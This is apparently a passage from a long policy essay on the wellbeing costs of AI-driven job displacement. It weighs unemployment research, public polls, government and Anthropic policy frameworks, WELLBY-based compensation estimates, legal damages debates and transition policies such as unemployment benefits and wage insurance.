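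Studies of lottery winners avoid one problem, because luck decides which players win. But most winners keep working, so these studies mainly show that people value work, and even that evidence is weaker than it looks. The average prize in a Swedish study was just under $400,000, or only $16,000 a year over 25 years, so many winners couldn't have afforded to stop working. An American study is more persuasive because the winners who kept working had won $5.2 million on average, though a few huge prizes could have raised that figure. Winners were also more likely to keep working if they already had rewarding jobs.

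The Gulf citizens are even weaker evidence about life without work, because they had jobs. In Arab countries, public sector workers are happier than private sector workers, but public sector jobs there have traditionally offered better pay, more security and lighter workloads.

The unemployed are a selected group too. A displaced claims handler who found that she liked being at home, and could afford it, would stop looking for work and no longer count as unemployed. Comparing unemployed people with voluntary retirees is therefore bound to make choice look important, because the retirees have what they want and the unemployed don't.

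The long-term unemployed Germans who retired are a better test of the norm. They regained only about a third of the wellbeing that men typically lose when they become unemployed. Chan and colleagues also cite a European study in which depression fell by 23% when people passed the early retirement age.

Being out of work may also harm people who chose to stop working. Research using differences between countries' pension rules has found that early retirement substantially reduces cognitive abilities such as memory. People might remain satisfied with their lives even as these abilities decline.

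The comparison groups therefore show that people can live well without a job, but they don't show that choice and norms matter more than work itself. Displaced workers didn't choose to leave their jobs, so retirees who felt forced out and mothers who wanted a job are better guides to how the claims handler would feel than people who happily retired.

### A society in which few people need to work

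AI might displace some people while most others keep working, or it might produce so much that few people need a job and everyone gets a share. The evidence on unemployment is useful for the first case, because the people studied also lived among others who worked. Chan and colleagues expect that the norm of having a job would survive uneven displacement, so those who lost their jobs would still suffer from breaking it.

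The same evidence is a poor guide to a society where hardly anyone has a job. In Hajdu and Hajdu's data, regional unemployment never rose above 33.4%, and within a typical region it varied by only about 7 percentage points. Nobody can tell from these data what would happen to the norm at 80% unemployment. Retirement might feel different too, since people often see it as a reward for years of work.

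In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, Stevenson uses evidence on income and history to consider a future with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at intellectual work. Richer people and people in richer countries report higher life satisfaction, so a society with AGI could be more satisfied if it shared its income widely. But a sense of purpose depends much less on income. In a survey of 132 countries, people in poorer countries were more likely to say their lives had an important purpose or meaning, partly because they were more religious. In Japan, purpose was more closely associated with volunteering and community life than with income.

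Stevenson also points out that work hasn't always been so central to people's identity. Many women who were shut out of paid work found meaning in relationships and their communities. This suggests that a society could learn to live without jobs, but it doesn't show how someone who had built her life around a career would feel during the change. She might not be able to predict that herself, like the East Germans who were too hopeful after reunification.

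The change could also take longer than a working life. In Britain between 1760 and 1840, output per person rose but real wages barely increased. Stevenson writes that the typical person born when the new machines were spreading stopped working before people like them saw any benefit. If the change to an AI economy were nearly as slow, a claims handler who lost her job near the start would spend the next five years among people who still went to work.

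## Do the public and policymakers expect the right psychological costs?

Most Americans dislike the idea of a world without paid work. *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* (Ramamurti, December 2025) reports a poll in which Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that robots and AI did almost all paid work. Overall, respondents strongly supported the idea that jobs provide dignity and purpose. Being free to pursue their own interests appealed most to younger people and non-voters, but fewer than 30% of even these groups thought it would be a good thing.

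They also preferred a government jobs guarantee to a universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) found a similar preference in a survey of 6,594 people. 54% wanted the government to prioritize creating jobs to protect people from AI-driven job losses, while 17% wanted it to prioritize paying people directly. But the survey offered "good-paying" jobs and payments that would cover only basic needs, so respondents could have chosen the jobs for the money alone.

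The March report ends by comparing how well different kinds of video increase support for Democrats. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, calls the report a "Democratic Party messaging document". That is a good reason to be wary of the wording, but Trump voters also chose jobs over direct payments, by 51% to 13%.

People elsewhere seem to agree, though less strongly. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* surveyed 1,041 people in 64 countries about two societies in which AI does most tasks, one that guaranteed everyone a job and one that guaranteed everyone an income. The job guarantee appealed to 52% and the income guarantee to 39%, while North Americans were almost evenly split. The participants were internet users, two-thirds of them under 35, so they don't represent the world's population.

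The guaranteed jobs came with shorter hours and better conditions. Only 27% of participants said their present job met their own standard of a good one, so most were comparing a guaranteed income with a better job than the one they had. Some wanted jobs for identity, purpose and companionship, while others feared that people with nothing to do would turn to drink or crime. Gina Neff, a Cambridge researcher interviewed about the survey in *People Want Jobs, Not UBI* (Perrigo, 2026), thinks people trust their own ability to get ahead through work more than they trust an AI economy to pay them a stable income. If she is right, people prefer jobs partly for security.

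Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* (2026) surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April. Nearly 1,000 of them answered an open-ended question about what people should do "to earn a living and feel like they have a purpose" as AI does more of the work. Most suggested other kinds of work. The most common suggestions overall were jobs that depend on human contact, such as nursing, teaching and therapy, though Republicans most often suggested skilled trades. Democrats proposed a universal basic income about seven times as often as Republicans. Because the question combines income and purpose, the answers can't show which one people thought would be harder to replace.

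Most other polls ask about the number of jobs or the economy, not about how unemployment would feel. The Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 71% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. *AI and the future of work* (Duffy, Simperl and Cohen, 2026) found that six in ten people in Britain thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it created, and half expected its impact to be worse than that of a normal recession. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports that majorities in most of the nine countries surveyed expected more jobs to disappear than to appear.

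### Why "people need jobs" isn't a forecast

Suppose everyone knew that losing work would lower the life satisfaction of 60 out of 100 people by two points and leave the other 40 unchanged. All 100 could reasonably agree that people need jobs, although only 60 should expect to feel worse themselves. The average fall would be 1.2 points, but nobody could work that out from the poll. Blue Rose also gave no date for the world it asked people to imagine, so their answers can't be checked against later ratings.

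People sound less attached to work when they describe their own lives. Verasight's *Jobs are more livelihood than identity* (2026) asked 1,000 American adults how they usually felt about their jobs. About 40% said their job was just what they did for a living, 30% said it gave them a sense of identity, and 27% weren't working. Among those with a job, 54% said it was just a living and 41% said it gave them a sense of identity. *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI* (Susskind, 2023) cites a survey of 17 advanced economies in which only 25% of adults mentioned their work when asked what gave their lives meaning.

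Some of the difference comes from the questions. A job can give someone dignity without being their identity, and people who answer in their own words don't list everything that matters to them. Verasight's *For most working Americans, their job is among the most important parts* (2026), which draws on the same survey, reports that most workers do rank their job among the most important parts of their lives. Wording also affects how many people say they are concerned. In the Blue Rose survey, 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI within a year, but only 52% were concerned about losing one for any reason, which includes AI.

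Even a worker's view of her own job isn't a forecast of how she would feel without it. The claims handler may call her job just a living because she has never had to fill her days without it. In the German survey described earlier, even people who didn't care much about a successful career felt happy less often when unemployed.

Blue Rose also asked about a world in which hardly anybody does paid work. She could be right that she would enjoy that world and still be miserable if she lost her job while most of her neighbours kept theirs, which is what would probably happen.

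### What officials count

The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) lists five gaps in the evidence: whether AI causes changes in employment or earnings, which workers are most at risk, how many new jobs appear, how quickly workers can move into them, and how the tasks within jobs are changing. It also proposes monitoring six groups of indicators, on topics such as AI's capabilities, business use of AI, wages and the tax base. Neither list includes wellbeing or health.

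The indicators are provisional, and officials may be studying the human side elsewhere. A minister told the House of Lords in February 2026 that the government's Future of Work Unit also works with "social philosophers" to understand AI's social effects, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2026). The review that called for such a unit a year earlier wanted it to connect employment policy with wellbeing, according to the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW). City AM's *Whitehall pledges skills drive as AI wounds UK's job market* reports that another minister mentioned "worker wellbeing" to MPs, but as one of the benefits the government hoped to get from AI. The gaps extend beyond psychological costs, since PoliticsHome quotes the employment minister as saying that the department responsible for unemployment benefits had made no current assessment of AI's potential effect on employment.

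In the United States, the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) is meant to cover AI's effects on GDP and the labour force, then investment, performance and adoption. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, has spoken more openly about the harm. According to Fortune (2026), one of the three futures he described in a February 2026 speech was a "jobless boom". In the text published by the BIS, an international institution for central banks, Barr expects AI's long-run effects to be "profoundly positive" but says it may "harm some workers" in the short term. A period that is short for an economy can still be a large part of a worker's career.

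Among AI companies, Anthropic (2026) comes closer to recognising the psychological cost. Its Economic Policy Framework recommends stronger measures as American unemployment rises from about 5% to about 10% and then beyond historical peaks. It also advises governments to watch labour force participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of national income. None of these signals measures how people feel. The company writes that financial support "is not sufficient" and that there is "dignity in work", but it concentrates on money because that problem is more tractable.

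The framework also avoids relying on the idea that work gives people something income doesn't, which it treats as a value judgment. That is only partly right, because the idea can be tested against data. In the German panel, unemployed people are clearly less satisfied than employed people with the same income. Whether governments should do something about this is a value judgment.

A month later, Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) went further by inviting trials of long-lasting unconditional payments that would measure wellbeing, family stability and how people structure their time, as well as employment and spending. It also lists wellbeing as an outcome to measure in trials that fund jobs in teaching, libraries and community health. The company therefore wants to know whether policies improve wellbeing, but under its plan a fall in wellbeing wouldn't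 be a reason to act.

### Expectations against the evidence

The table sets the polls, the UK assessment and Anthropic's framework beside the evidence on earlier job losses.

| | Evidence from unemployment | Polls | UK assessment and Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fall in life satisfaction | About one point for German men, a little over half a point for women | People would lose something important, but no amount | No estimate |
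| Recovery | Little for men who stay unemployed; probably most or all of it in steady new work | No time period | Employment and how quickly people change jobs |
| Differences between people | Larger losses for men and people with poor job prospects; more lasting harm after repeated unemployment | Opinions by party, age or country | Differences in exposure to AI and in jobs |
| Share not explained by income | Probably more than half | Most people stress purpose, but give no share | Anthropic accepts that money isn't enough; neither gives a share |

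The public is right that a job provides more than pay. The polls can't show whether people overestimate or underestimate the psychological harm of losing one, because none of them includes a question about how large they expect that harm to be.

Officials who track employment will see much of the recovery in wellbeing, since a new job helps most people more than the passage of time does. But they would count the claims handler as recovered on the day she started any job, even if AI took over that job six months later. Their figures on exposure to AI also won't show who suffers most, because a young analyst may be more exposed than a 58-year-old clerk but find new work much sooner.

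An official can underestimate the harm of losing a job while the worker overestimates it. Suppose two men each lose one point of life satisfaction for as long as they are out of work, and lost pay accounts for a third of that drop, as in the German estimate for men that allowed for savings. One finds steady work after a year and recovers fully, while the other stays jobless for five years. An official who counts only the effect of lost pay underestimates the harm to both. Both men expected to be a point less satisfied for three years, whether or not they found work, so the first overestimated the harm and the second underestimated it.

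| Losses over five years, in WELLBYs | Actual | Official's estimate | Worker's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds steady work after one year | 1 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Stays jobless | 5 | 1.7 | 3 |

The official's estimate is too low in both cases. The first man's forecast was far too gloomy, while the second man's wasn't gloomy enough. Lowering every worker's forecast of harm because people tend to exaggerate would make the second man's error worse, and he most needs help. Newly unemployed Germans seem to have made the same two kinds of error in their forecasts.

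### The case for leaving wellbeing out

Unemployment is a fair guide to the psychological harm, because the loss per person changes little over the first few years without work, and it is much easier to track than life satisfaction. If unemployment rose from 5% to 10% and each newly unemployed person lost one point of life satisfaction, the average in the labour force would fall by only 0.05 points. With a typical standard deviation of about 2 points, the difference between two surveys of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 0.18 points, so a government that waited for life satisfaction to fall could miss a severe recession.

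This is a good argument for Anthropic's choice of trigger. Still, the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, people who have found a new job but still suffer lasting psychological harm from losing the old one, and people who fear losing their job. Tracking labour force participation, as Anthropic also recommends, would help count the first group but not the other two.

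Officials could also reply that they face bigger uncertainties. The studies that the Council of Economic Advisers lists put AI's effect on GDP anywhere from about 1% to more than 45%. When forecasts differ that much, nobody can say even to within a wide range how many people will lose their jobs, and knowing precisely how each of them would feel would do little to improve an estimate of the total harm to wellbeing.

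A more principled objection, from liberal political philosophy, is that the state should let people decide for themselves what makes a good life, and would be taking sides if it promoted work as a source of meaning. Susskind points out that John Rawls recognised the importance of meaningful work but left it off his list of the basic goods that a just society distributes. Susskind doubts that governments could stay neutral if AI left too few jobs, because neutrality assumes that people can choose among many kinds of work. A UBI would suit people who can find meaning outside work, while a jobs guarantee would suit those who can't. Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* rejects neutrality outright and calls for national policy to favour work and human contribution.

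The principle that governments should be neutral about how people live is a stronger objection to prescribing a way of life than to measuring life satisfaction. A life satisfaction question lets each person apply their own standard, so someone who is happier without a job can say so. Governments can collect those answers without deciding in advance that work is good for everyone.

A harder objection to answer, which Susskind shares, is that evidence from societies built around work may not apply to a society where most adults have no work. This gives officials good reason not to put a number on the psychological cost of a distant, largely jobless future, but a much weaker reason not to do so for the next few years.

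For those years, leaving out wellbeing does the most damage when officials choose between policies. If they count only income, a payment that replaced the claims handler's full salary would appear to leave her no worse off.

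## How much compensation would make up for a lost job, and whose estimate should count?

A payment that replaced the claims handler's full salary would probably still leave her less satisfied with her life. To estimate how much more money she would need, economists use wellbeing surveys to compare how much unemployment lowers life satisfaction with how much extra income raises it.

### The income that would offset unemployment

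A simple version of the equation behind these estimates is:

life satisfaction = b × ln(income) − u × unemployed + other influences

"Unemployed" is 1 for unemployed people and 0 for people with jobs, so u is the loss of satisfaction from unemployment at the same income. The income coefficient, b, measures how strongly satisfaction depends on income. Because the equation uses the natural logarithm of income (ln), equal percentage increases in income add equal amounts of satisfaction. Going from £20,000 to £40,000 a year adds as much as going from £40,000 to £80,000.

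Suppose the claims handler's income is M when she has a job. To be equally satisfied while unemployed, she would need a higher income, N:

b × ln(N) − u = b × ln(M)

N = M × e^(u/b)

compensation = N − M = M × (e^(u/b) − 1)

This sum comes on top of her lost pay, because u already holds income constant.

HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021), which British officials use to put a money value on wellbeing, gives 0.46 points for u and 1.96 for b. It puts average earnings at £30,673 in 2019. If the claims handler earned that much, she would need her old salary plus another 26% (about £8,100 a year) to make up for losing her job.

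Other published coefficients give wildly different answers. The table shows the extra income she would need each year.

| Income coefficient | Loss of 0.46 points | Loss of 1.08 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.96 (British estimate) | £8,100 | £22,500 |
| 0.98 (half the British estimate) | £18,400 | £61,700 |
| 0.26 (German estimate for men) | £149,000 | £1.92 million |

Winkelmann and Winkelmann estimated both the loss of 1.08 points and the coefficient of 0.26 for German men, so the £1.92 million combines two results from one study.

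The sums are large because if income has little effect on satisfaction, it takes a lot of money to offset even a moderate loss. Each extra pound also adds less satisfaction than the one before. The £1.92 million figure depends on the pattern among people with ordinary incomes continuing up to incomes more than 60 times as high, which the German data can hardly confirm.

The compensation estimates are uncertain mainly because b is hard to estimate. Halving b more than doubles the compensation, so a modest error in b changes the answer a lot. The German coefficient is probably too low, for the reasons given earlier, and £1.92 million is not a credible figure for an actual payment.

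The answer also depends on whether she is being paid to lose the job or paying to keep it. With the German coefficients, she would need £1.92 million a year to accept unemployment but would pay at most £30,200 a year to avoid it, since she can't give up more than she earns. With the British coefficients, the two sums are £8,100 and £6,400. HM Treasury generally prefers the amount people would need to accept a loss, on the principle that they have a right to their present situation. That principle is easier to defend for a flooded home than for a job, because most employees have no right to keep a job their employer no longer needs.

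### Pricing the loss in WELLBYs

HM Treasury's standard method is simpler because it values every point of life satisfaction equally, at £13,000 per WELLBY in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000.

The lower figure comes from the government's existing value for a year of life in full health, which was £70,158 in 2019 prices. Healthy people rate their lives at about 8, and HM Treasury assumes that a life rated at 1 is about as bad as death. Dividing £70,158 by the seven-point difference gives £10,023 per point. The assumption about death is a judgement based on little data. One small study put the equivalent rating at about 2, which would raise the value of a point to £11,700.

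The upper figure, £15,649, is average earnings (£30,673) divided by the income coefficient (1.96). HM Treasury rounds both the upper and lower figures and takes the midpoint. It applies the same price to rich and poor people for fairness. The UK government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper* also gives ease of use as a criterion.

The official value of a WELLBY is still £13,000 in 2019 prices. The 2026 edition of the *Green Book*, the UK government's guide to judging spending proposals, refers officials to the wellbeing guidance for the latest value. In June 2026 an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update that guidance, and she announced no new figure, according to *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) in Hansard, the parliamentary record. But HM Treasury tells officials to adjust the value for inflation and economic growth. If prices had risen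 by 30% since 2019 and output per person hadn't changed, a WELLBY would now be worth £16,900. The sums below are in 2019 prices.

Odermatt and Stutzer's estimates cover both the actual and the expected loss for newly unemployed Germans. The actual loss shrank from 0.818 points in the first year to 0.161 in the sixth, and the yearly losses add up to 2.16 WELLBYs per person.

Interviewers asked only about life in five years, so calculating the expected total requires an assumption about the years in between. People began 0.818 points down and predicted that they would end up 0.375 points down. If they expected to improve at a steady rate, they expected to lose an average of 0.597 points a year, or 3.58 WELLBYs over the six periods. The table also includes the same calculation for people who became unemployed because their workplace closed.

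| | WELLBYs | At £10,000 | At £13,000 | At £16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All newly unemployed, actual | 2.16 | £21,600 | £28,100 | £34,600 |
| All newly unemployed, expected | 3.58 | £35,800 | £46,500 | £57,300 |
| Plant closures, actual | 2.80 | £28,000 | £36,400 | £44,800 |
| Plant closures, expected | 5.14 | £51,400 | £66,800 | £82,200 |

At the central price, newly unemployed people expected a loss worth £18,400 more than the average loss they experienced. The difference could be smaller or larger if they didn't expect to recover in a straight line. If they expected to be only 0.375 points down from the second year onwards, the expected loss would be 2.69 WELLBYs, or £35,000. If they expected no improvement until the sixth year, it would be 4.47 WELLBYs, or £58,000. The expected loss is therefore larger than the actual one on any steady path to recovery, but it could be anywhere from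 a quarter larger to twice as large.

Official calculations give future losses slightly less weight, but this makes little difference over six years. HM Treasury's discount rate for wellbeing, 1.5% a year, would reduce the actual loss by about 2%. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) recommends a general rate of 3%, which would reduce it by about 4%, or by less if the price of a WELLBY rose over time.

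None of these sums includes lost pay, because Odermatt and Stutzer held household income constant. A worker who lost £20,000 in wages after benefits would need that £20,000 as well.

### What an average award does to people who stay jobless

The 2.16 WELLBY figure is an average across people who soon found work and people who never did. Germans who stayed jobless for five years were still about 0.65 points below their earlier level at the end, having recovered very little. If such a person stays about 0.7 points below their earlier level for six years, the total loss is 4.2 WELLBYs, or £54,600.

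Suppose 25 out of 100 newly unemployed people stay jobless throughout, which is roughly the share the earlier calculation implies. For the average loss to be 2.16 WELLBYs, the other 75 must lose an average of 1.48 each. The table shows the effect of giving all 100 the average award.

| | Loss per person | Award | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 who stay jobless | £54,600 | £28,100 | £26,500 too little |
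| 75 others | £19,200 | £28,100 | £8,800 too much |

The total paid is right, but the people who suffer most receive about half of what they lose. An award of £46,500, based on the more pessimistic forecasts, would still leave them £8,100 short.

Asking people on the first day how bad they expected unemployment to be wouldn't solve this problem, because those who would stay jobless predicted almost the same loss as everyone else. Payments that last as long as a person is unemployed would match the harm more closely. At 0.7 points a year, they would be about £9,100 a year on top of lost pay. HM Treasury's lower British estimate, which assumes people don't adapt while unemployed, gives £5,980 a year. Neither would cover a worker who found a job and lost it again, unless payments restarted. Generous payments might also lead some people to search less hard for work.

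### Are courts paying for losses that people don't feel?

Legal scholars have argued about a similar problem in injury cases. American courts can award money for pain and suffering and for lost enjoyment of life, so jurors have to estimate how an injury will affect someone else's happiness for years. Workers who lose their jobs lawfully don't usually receive such awards, but any payment for the psychological harm of displacement would require a similar estimate.

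Sunstein (2008) argues in *Illusory Losses* that courts may be compensating people for unhappiness they won't experience. People often report nearly the same happiness after a serious misfortune as before it, because they adapt and spend most of their time thinking about other things. If they overlook this when predicting their own feelings, they will probably overlook it when judging another person's loss. On this argument, the £18,400 difference between the expected and the actual loss would be illusory, and a court that relied on the forecasts would award too much.

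But Sunstein makes an exception for harms such as chronic pain, which people can't help noticing and don't get used to. Long unemployment seems to be such a harm, at least for the German men described earlier. His argument therefore supports lower awards for workers who quickly find good jobs, but not for those who remain unemployed.

Ubel and Loewenstein (2008), in *Pain and Suffering Awards*, accept much of the evidence on adaptation. People who become paralysed or blind may return to nearly normal happiness, so awards based only on their feelings would be small. Ubel and Loewenstein think awards should be larger, because people legitimately care about what they can do as well as how they feel. Sunstein also accepts that people should be compensated for lost capabilities even if they are no less happy, so he disagrees with Ubel and Loewenstein less than his title, *Illusory Losses*, suggests.

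The claims handler might take a job watching security cameras and be as cheerful as before within two years. She would still have lost the use of skills that took her 15 years to learn, and perhaps any realistic chance of doing skilled work again. An award based on her mood would not cover that loss. An award based on life satisfaction might cover some of it, since she can consider her career when she rates her life. Adding a separate payment for lost capabilities could then compensate her twice for part of the loss.

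The choice of measure makes an unusually large difference for unemployment. In the monthly German surveys, life satisfaction fell clearly when people lost their jobs, but their moment-to-moment happiness didn't. A court that compensated people only for unpleasant feelings might award almost nothing, while one that used life satisfaction would award tens of thousands of pounds.

Bagenstos and Schlanger (2007), in *Hedonic Damages, Hedonic Adaptation, and Disability*, are concerned with how damages for lost enjoyment of life portray disabled people. To win them, lawyers emphasise that their clients are now compromised and damaged. Courts often uphold the awards because they assume that disability necessarily makes life less enjoyable, which fits a wider view of disability as a tragedy. Payments for the misery of unemployment could have a similar effect. Workers would have a reason to present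 themselves as ruined, and the payments might strengthen the belief that people without jobs can't live well, which is part of what makes unemployment painful. Paying only for lost earnings and opportunities would avoid this, but it would leave out distress that many unemployed people feel.

Claiming compensation could itself affect how people adapt to a loss. Swedloff, replying to three legal scholars, points out that their argument about adaptation and the settlement of lawsuits depends on how strongly people adapt to injuries and how a lawsuit affects that adaptation. If people feel better partly because they stop thinking about a loss, a worker who spends three years proving how much hers has hurt may take longer to recover. A fixed payment that doesn't require her to prove distress would avoid that risk, though it would match her own loss less exactly.

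### The loss people choose by and the loss they live through

The dispute is partly about two meanings of "utility", the economist's word for how good or bad something is for a person. Decision utility is the weight a worker gives an outcome when choosing. If she would turn down £5,000 a year to keep her job, her choice implies she values the job at £5,000 more than its pay. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome is for her while she lives through it. The two can differ if she predicts her feelings badly or chooses for reasons other than how she will feel.

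Britain's *Green Book* bases wellbeing values on what happened to people in the past, not on their predictions. HM Treasury suggests using such evidence where people are likely to mispredict how a change will affect them. On that basis, officials would value the average loss from unemployment at £28,100 rather than £46,500.

The valuation still depends partly on people's predictions. Officials measure the lost points from experience, but the lower price they put on each point comes from surveys in which people said how much they would pay to reduce risks to their lives. Those people were also imagining something that hadn't happened to them.

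People don't always exaggerate losses. HM Treasury compares two ways of valuing floods for a British water company. Researchers asked some customers what they would pay to reduce the risk of flooding, and separately estimated how much actual floods had lowered life satisfaction.

| Type of flood | What people said they would pay | Value based on life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Water inside the home | £32,900 | £42,200 |
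| Sewage inside the home | £101,500 | £145,200 |
| Sewage outside the home | £7,200 | £16,400 |

For every type, the harm people experienced was worth more than the amount they said they would pay. They may have underestimated how bad a flood would be. But HM Treasury thinks the difference may arise because they were answering about a risk they might never face, while the other estimates came from actual floods. An official therefore can't assume that an estimate based on experience will always be lower than one based on what people say they would pay.

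If a payment is meant to make up for harm that workers have suffered, their actual experience is a better basis than their forecasts, as long as the payment depends on how long they are out of work. Payments based on forecasts would give the most to the workers who were most frightened, even if they soon recovered. A worker's own forecast matters more when she is free to refuse. If her employer offers her £28,100 to leave voluntarily and she expects a loss worth £46,500, she will probably say no, regardless of how the average worker later felt.

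### Paying workers to give up their jobs

A wage buyout is an offer to keep paying people if they stop working. To reduce nitrogen pollution, the Dutch government offered dairy farmers more than the full value of their farms to close them, and nationwide protests followed. In an earlier poll, 40% of the farmers said they would consider giving up their business for the right price.

*On Paying Workers to Stop Working* (Pelc, 2025) reports three survey experiments, with more than 7,500 people, on how Americans would react to being paid to stop working. In the first, employed people rated from 1 to 10 how willing they would be to leave their current job "for the foreseeable future" in return for a monthly cheque equal to their full salary. 69% leaned towards accepting and about a quarter leaned towards refusing. Just under 32% were completely willing, and just over 8% weren't willing at all.

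Some people would refuse to give up their job even for full pay, so a government that offered full pay to everyone couldn't assume that nobody would lose out. More surprisingly, most people seem willing to give up their job for no more than its pay, although the British coefficients imply that an unemployed person would need 26% more than that to be as satisfied as before.

Workers may be underestimating what they would lose. But a buyout should be less painful than unemployment, because people choose it, have a steady income and don't have to look for work. The question mentioned only their current job, so some may have planned to take another. The study didn't follow anyone who accepted such an offer, so it can't show which explanation is right.

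Who pays also matters. Average willingness was 7.07 when the former employer paid and 6.39 when the government did. Workers may see the first payment as earned and the second as a handout. In a later experiment, Republicans were more wary than others of a government programme that would replace their income for life, but no less willing to stop working after a lottery win of the same value. Protestants were more reluctant to stop working in both cases, so dislike of government doesn't fully explain people's unwillingness to give up work.

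In another experiment, Pelc told people that they would keep their salary and health insurance but would have to either stop working or halve their hours. Average willingness was 8.17 for halving their hours and 6.86 for stopping completely, though stopping should have been more popular if work were only a burden. People may want to keep their identity and colleagues, as Pelc suggests. They may also want to keep their skills up to date in case the payments end, since this experiment didn't promise them for life.

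People whose jobs were more exposed to automation were more willing to accept a buyout, and they identified less with their work. That might make a buyout easier to arrange for the claims handler than for someone in a safer occupation. But her willingness wouldn't show that her job mattered little to her. If she expected to lose it within two years anyway, a low offer could look attractive only because the alternative was redundancy without a buyout.

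## Which transition policies protect wellbeing?

Compensation makes up for a loss that has already happened. Other policies try to reduce the loss by replacing income while people are out of work, getting them back to work sooner or helping them into better jobs. Most evaluations measure employment and earnings, and few measure how people feel, so researchers often have to estimate the effect on wellbeing roughly from the reduction in time spent out of work.

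### Unemployment benefits

Unemployment benefits can protect wellbeing by limiting money worries. Cylus, Glymour and Avendano (2014) point out in *Do Generous Unemployment Benefit Programs Reduce Suicide Rates?* that benefits may also reassure people who still have jobs. Workers can qualify without predicting anything, but they must apply, and only about two-thirds of eligible Americans do.

Cylus and colleagues examined how suicide rates changed as unemployment rose in American states between 1968 and 2008, and whether the change depended on the maximum unemployment benefit that state law allowed. They used the legal maximum rather than comparing people who claimed benefits with people who didn't, because the two groups differ in ways that would make the comparison misleading. At average benefit levels, each extra percentage point of unemployment was associated with 0.18 more suicides a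 year per 100,000 working-age adults. Their estimates imply an increase of about 0.13 where the maximum benefit was 10% higher. In a state with a million working-age adults, the difference is roughly one death every two years for each extra percentage point of unemployment.

Hill, Regmi and Swensen (2026), in *The Mitigating Effects of Unemployment Insurance on Short-Run Mortality*, studied deaths in American counties after mass layoffs between 1995 and 2010. Suicides among people aged 25 to 54 rose in the three months after the layoffs, but they rose less in states with higher unemployment benefits. Hill and colleagues conclude that an extra $100 in the maximum weekly benefit offsets more than a quarter of the rise, but they found no such effect on drug overdose deaths.

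The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. As the equation is written, the estimated rise is 0.23 suicides per 100,000 people where the maximum benefit is zero, and each $100 of benefits reduces that rise by 0.06. At the average maximum of $356 a week, the predicted rise is only about 0.02. Either ordinary benefits already prevent nearly all of these deaths, which seems too good to be true, or the estimates aren't precise enough to show how many they prevent.

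Suicide rates are also a poor measure of how most unemployed people feel. Some of the survey studies that Hill and colleagues review measure this more directly. Longer unemployment benefits during the Great Recession improved unemployed Americans' self-reported mental health, and a comparison of 26 countries found that unemployment did less harm to wellbeing, but no less harm to health, where benefits were more generous.

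*Job loss, wealth and depression during the great recession* (2014) followed workers aged 50 to 64 and found that losing a job because a firm closed raised their depression scores by 28.2% in the United States and 7.5% in 13 European countries. The effect was larger for poorer Americans than for richer ones, but it did not vary with wealth in Europe. *Stronger welfare policies meant that older workers who lost their jobs* (Riumallo-Herl, 2014), by one of the same researchers, attributes the difference between the two regions to Europe's benefits. The pattern by wealth fits this explanation, since people need their savings less if the state replaces their income.

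But other things differed too. Riumallo-Herl writes that European benefits gave older workers a route into early retirement. Some of the Europeans may have felt better because they could call themselves retired, like the long-term unemployed Germans described earlier. The American estimate is also very imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 9% to 48%. *Preventing depression in high-income countries*, a review, lists an earlier study that used the same American survey for 1994 to 2002 and found that business closures had no effect on depressive symptoms, so the recession itself may have made the later closures so harmful.

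Unemployment benefits probably protect mental health, especially for people without savings, but they don't prevent most of the fall in life satisfaction. German benefits are generous by American standards, and German men still lost about a point of life satisfaction when they became unemployed.

### Topping up a lower wage

Wage insurance pays displaced workers who take a job with lower pay. The best-studied version was part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme for people who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. Workers aged 50 or over could get half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years if the new job paid no more than $50,000 a year. Each worker could receive at most $10,000 in total. A claims handler who went from $50,000 to $40,000 would have received $5,000 a year.

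In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) used records for 76,500 workers to compare people just old enough to qualify for wage insurance with people slightly too young. The rules for disability benefits also change at age 50, so they subtracted the difference between the same age groups at firms whose applications for trade assistance had failed.

Workers who qualified were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, but the difference had disappeared after four years. Over those four years, they earned more than $18,000 extra and spent almost four months less out of work. Their new jobs don't seem to have been worse. The extra tax revenue and the savings on unemployment benefits more than covered the cost of the scheme.

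Hyman and colleagues didn't measure wellbeing. If being without work is as bad for these Americans as unemployment was for German men, four fewer months without work would save each eligible worker about 0.3 WELLBYs, worth roughly £4,100 at HM Treasury's central price. This estimate is probably a little too high, because some of the Americans weren't looking for work, and people outside the labour force tend to be less unhappy than the unemployed.

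Wage insurance can help workers who didn't foresee needing it, but badly designed rules can make the benefit depend on their forecasts. An early version of the American scheme required people to find a job within 26 weeks and to choose between wage insurance and retraining. Few took it up, and more than 40% of the eligible workers who found jobs took longer than 26 weeks. A Canadian trial had a similar deadline, and many participants couldn't find full-time work in time. In Germany, workers had to apply before they started the new job, and telling more of them about the scheme hardly increased take-up. Deadlines are a particular problem for people who are too optimistic about how soon they will find work, since they may turn down a job in month four and learn in month seven that they no longer qualify for the subsidy.

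### Retraining

Retraining requires much more foresight from a worker. The claims handler has to accept that her occupation won't recover, give up months of possible earnings, and pick a new one in which employers will still be hiring when she finishes.

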